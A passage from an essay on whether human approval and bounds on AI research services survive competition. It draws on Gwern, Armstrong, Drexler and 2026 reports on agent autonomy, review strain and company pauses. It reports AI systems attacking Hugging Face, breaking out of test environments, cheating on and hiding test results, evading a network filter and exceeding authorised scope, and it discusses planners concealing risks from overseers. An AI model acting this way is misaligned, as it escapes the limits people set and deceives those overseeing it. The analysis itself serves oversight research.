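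The horizon column needs more caution than the others. The selection formulas of the robot scientist and of programs that choose data mixtures show directly that nothing after the end of the task counts. GPT-5, Kosmos and Robin get their task from written instructions to general language models. Their entries describe how people have divided up the work, which may differ from how far ahead the models plan. A laboratory could investigate this by telling GPT-5 that the current round was the last. GPT-5 should then stop listing ideas for future reagents, since they would no longer serve any purpose.

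These systems are good evidence that bounded research services can be useful. They found cheaper recipes, better materials and a possible treatment for an eye disease without an open-ended goal. They are much weaker evidence that the same bounds would hold for more capable systems. Kosmos stays within its dataset partly because it can't fetch other data, and Robin leaves experiments to people partly because it can't write the full instructions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a limited task, but they could look for help outside it.

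## Does competition wear the bounds away?

Some of the bounds on Kosmos and Robin remain because the systems can't yet work without them. Once developers give such a system outside data or robots, its bounds last only as long as the people running it choose to keep them. Those people have rivals, and a laboratory whose staff approve every experiment may lose to one that runs experiments without approval.

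Gwern expects bounded services to lose. His economic argument is that people want results, and advice is only a substitute. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, and an investor would rather have the profit than a good stock tip. He also argues that having a person check every step limits the speed of the whole process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one step of a process, the other steps take up more of the total time, so each further improvement helps less.

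### What an hour of approval costs

Suppose a laboratory's staff take an hour to approve each experiment, and the equipment stands idle while they do. If an experiment lasts T hours, dropping the approval makes each cycle (T + 1)/T times as fast.

| Experiment | Cycle with approval | Cycle without | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day round of yeast growth | 49 hours | 48 hours | 1.02 times |
| Ten-hour assay | 11 hours | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
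| Ten-minute computation | 70 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 times |
| One-minute computation | 61 minutes | 1 minute | 61 times |

The pressure to drop approval should therefore be weak in biology and strong in fast digital research, which includes much of the research on AI itself. The pressure also grows as the machines improve. If a laboratory makes its ten-minute computation ten times faster but keeps the 60-minute approval, the cycle shortens only from 70 minutes to 61. Gwern adds that replacing the human may be worthwhile even if the replacement is worse in most respects, provided it is fast or cheap enough.

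But the staff can approve experiments in batches. If they spend an hour approving a run of fifty ten-minute computations, the run takes 560 minutes with approval and 500 without. Dropping the approval makes it only 1.12 times as fast, so a bounded run already has most of the speed of an unbounded agent.

This defence weakens as computations get faster. At one minute each, the fifty take 50 minutes, and dropping the approval would make the run 2.2 times as fast. The staff could bring that factor back down to 1.12 by allowing 500 computations in a run. Competition could therefore lead them to keep a budget but let the service run ten times as many computations between one human decision and the next.

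Gwern's best historical example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Chess suits Gwern's argument unusually well because each game quickly produces an indisputable score and a bad move harms nobody. Even so, people kept the slow preparation before the game, which is roughly what a laboratory does when it writes a menu of experiments.

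His military example is more worrying. The US Air Force had great difficulty hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was turning the overseers into rubber stamps. Overseers under such pressure can keep their formal authority but lose the time to use it. Gwern accepts that law, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

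### When the best plan is to remove the limits

The pressure might also come from a system's own advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner has. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anyone involved. He argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. The plan could do this without being explicit about it, either as a side effect or by getting people into the habit of consulting the tool often and following whatever it recommends.

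One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent.

Which of them is right depends on what the service produces. The reagent service only ranks group tests, so it can't recommend giving the selector control of the robot. The allocator in the fifty-week laboratory writes plans, so Armstrong's argument applies to it. A planner asked how to speed up ten-minute computations would probably rank dropping the approval first, because few other changes could make them seven times as fast. It could recommend this without any hidden motive, and the staff might well agree. Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time",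 which seems to me the harder problem.

Armstrong adds that a tool might conceal such a plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. Drexler proposes removing the incentive to conceal by scoring each plan as if people will follow it. Suppose a plan would produce ten answers if the staff followed it, and the chance that they follow it is 50% if the description is honest and 90% if it leaves out the risks. If the planner is scored on results, the expected number of answers is five with the honest description and nine with the other, so the planner gains by leaving out the risks. If its score assumes that the staff follow the plan, the number is ten either way, and it gains nothing by misleading them.

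Drexler concedes that competition may defeat this safeguard. Developers who succeed by selling the advice clients like best have a reason to make advice appealing, even if it is harmful. A company that judged its experiment selector by how many laboratories renewed their subscriptions would have the same problem, even if each run of the selector was short.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers can't produce docile tools just by wanting to. In their view, training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. Developers wanted neither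 behavior, but their training methods reward cheating that the developers fail to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies are trying to build agents anyway, because users want them and investors are excited about them.

They are clearly right about the commercial demand. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that the share of projects on the software site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Their examples of initiative count against a menu that exists only as an instruction, because both models went beyond what people had permitted in order to finish, or appear to finish, an assigned task. But the examples don't show that either model had an aim that outlasted the task, so they do less damage to the services reply than they first appear to.

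### Competition as a source of bounds

Drexler thinks competition can also favour bounds. Competitive systems have to deliver results with limited time and resources, so a selector that used tests on questions nobody had asked would put its laboratory at a disadvantage. He expects curiosity and long-standing ambition to lead some people to build open-ended agents, but argues that commercial and military competition don't in themselves require them. If computation is too cheap to discourage waste, developers can penalize a system for using it during training by more than its actual cost.

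This is a good defence of a narrow question, but it doesn't protect approval. Approval also costs money, so the competitive pressure that removes a selector's idle investigations can remove the technician who reads its requests too.

Drexler relies for oversight on people guiding and monitoring research from outside the loop, without delaying it. But he makes this argument only for basic AI research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, which he says need not affect the outside world directly. He expects many applications that do act on the world to need extensive human involvement.

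His division fits the approval arithmetic well. The pressure to remove people is strongest in fast digital research, where he thinks they can most safely step back, and approval adds relatively little time to slow physical experiments. But digital research can affect the outside world when its boundaries fail. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, which is part of developing AI rather than applying it.

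Monitoring from outside also becomes less effective as the loop speeds up. If someone reads the log every eight hours, 48 computations finish between readings when each takes ten minutes, and 480 when each takes one minute. Reading the log still doesn't delay the loop, but a mistake can affect ten times as many later experiments before anyone notices it.

### Is choosing an experiment a tactical decision?

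Drexler concedes that the need for speed will lead people to hand some decisions entirely to AI. He calls these decisions tactical, and they include guiding missiles and high-frequency trading. He expects people to keep strategic decisions, which have higher stakes, less urgency and less obvious criteria. He argues that an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person in a hurry can scan the list and choose by instinct. He adds that a slow decision can allow for a fast response. For example, US planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for immediate strikes.

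By this standard, choosing the next test within a run is tactical, because the decision comes up often, each test costs little, and a formula can rank the options. Choosing the question, the set of possible tests and the budget is strategic. The services reply also assigns tactical choices to machines and strategic ones to people, so the need for speed gives a laboratory little reason to hand over the choices that set a service's bounds.

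But the line between strategic and tactical decisions moves as experiments get faster. When a researcher needs a week to test an idea, deciding which idea to test is a strategic decision. If agents can test one in ten minutes, they can get through nearly fifty in a working day, and a meeting about each would seem absurd. People could lose much of their control over the direction of research this way without deciding to give it up. Some choices, such as whether to let a program use the internet, have high stakes however fast the experiments are. A laboratory that sorts decisions only by the time and resources they require could easily treat these as tactical too.

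### Reliability and rivalry

A laboratory may also have a good reason to drop approval, which is that its systems now make fewer mistakes. From outside, this looks the same as giving in to competition. The two causes are easier to separate if we compare what an approval costs with what it saves. Let K be the cost of approving one experiment, including the delay, p the chance that approval catches a serious mistake, and L the loss to the laboratory that this prevents. Approval pays for itself if

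p × L > K

The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | p | L | p × L | K | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $200 | Yes |
| The system becomes ten times as reliable | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $100 | $200 | No |
| A close rival makes delay more expensive | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Other people bear nine-tenths of the loss | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 | $200 | No |

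The experiments become safer only when the system becomes more reliable. A close rival leaves the danger unchanged but gives the laboratory more to lose by waiting. When other people bear most of the loss, the laboratory drops approval even without a rival or a better system. In that case, a law that made the laboratory pay for all the damage would restore approval. With a close rival, the law would also need a penalty of more than $1 million.

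If people check less because the systems are reliable, they should cut back most where systems seldom fail, and resume checking after a failure. If they check less because they are short of time, they should cut back most where checking takes longest, however well the system performs there.

### What has happened to each bound

Most of the public evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its models, many of them through Claude Code, its programming agent. The company used Claude to classify much of the data.

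Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. People who had used it for fewer than fifty sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Experienced users seem to be replacing participation with monitoring, much as Drexler said people could. Part of the change may be people adjusting a default setting they never liked.

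Time pressure also seems to matter. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If supervision depended only on reliability, people should watch difficult work more closely. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is close to Gwern's point. It also suggests that experienced users may do more of the complex work.

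The closest measure of a budget in these data is how long the agent works in one turn before it stops. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't fully explain it. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger tasks.

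The clearest evidence that people intervene less because AI has become more reliable comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December, the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also faces competition, however, so these figures don't rule it out as a further cause.

Agents often get a wider menu of actions by asking for it. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing credentials or other access. A person can refuse each request, but granting it is usually the quickest way to get the work done. Anthropic estimates that 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. In a sample of almost a million actions, that is still about 8,000, although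 some may have been simulated.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the number of approvals required partly supports it, since approving a well-designed run once could protect people better than fifty hurried approvals within it.

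People's control over the question has lasted better than their control over each action. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 in which agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. (The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.)

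This is close to the arrangement recommended in the services reply, and it worked well. But people may be tempted to go further, because the agents' computation cost about $22 an hour, probably less than the time of anyone qualified to supervise them.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation. At each of 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, a model saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A second model, which could see how the session ended, compared this suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. On these figures, the April model would beat the researcher more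 than half the time only if the researcher had gone off course in over two-thirds of the decisions. Nobody knows in advance which decisions those are, so the test doesn't yet justify letting the model choose every step.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index and reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If the figures are even roughly right, the share of work that people direct closely is shrinking quickly.

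OpenAI said in the same month that its staff still decide what to work on, which ideas and findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is also a company's account of itself, and it doesn't show how much thought each decision gets. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that experiments per researcher in mid-August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. A researcher who runs twice as many experiments in the same working day has half as long to think about each. The number of proposed experiments that people reject would be a better sign of whether they are still choosing.

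OpenAI also claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. At least on longer tasks, then, people remain involved partly because the agents can't yet work reliably without them, and this protection will fade as the agents improve.

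Review is already under strain. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that human review has become a bottleneck. If an engineer used to spend a tenth of the week reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much would take four-fifths of the week. An automated reviewer now checks each change, but Anthropic estimates that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, so it is useful as an addition to other checks rather than a replacement for them.

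Some of the other figures are opinions. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff estimated how much more they produced with the company's best model than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR also objected that the report's argument left out how much AI could speed up AI research before automating it completely. A similar point applies to the bounds, since the amount of research between human decisions can grow a great deal while people still formally set the priorities.

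Anthropic reports that the length of task its models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. This makes longer runs more tempting, but none of these figures measures an agent's horizon, because a system that can do longer tasks may still have an objective that ends with the run.

### Pauses, promises and laws

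Competition doesn't simply wear bounds away. Several times in 2026, companies stopped work that gives them a lead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its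 authorised scope in internal tests.

The reliability account predicts these decisions. The incidents showed that mistakes were more likely, or more harmful, than the companies had assumed, and the companies restored some limits even though it slowed them down. But they did so after agents had got outside their bounds.

Anthropic's change of policy in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, points the other way. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the case of the laboratory with a close rival, because the decision can change with the rival's position even if the danger stays the same.

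Anthropic later said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argued that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. It said that verifying a pause is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. It added that a pause would need agreed rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

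Governments could solve part of this problem by putting the same limits on every company, but so far some have added rules while others have delayed them. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so if an auditor discovered that a company had lengthened its agents' runs tenfold or stopped reading their requests, nobody could use the accord to make the company change back.
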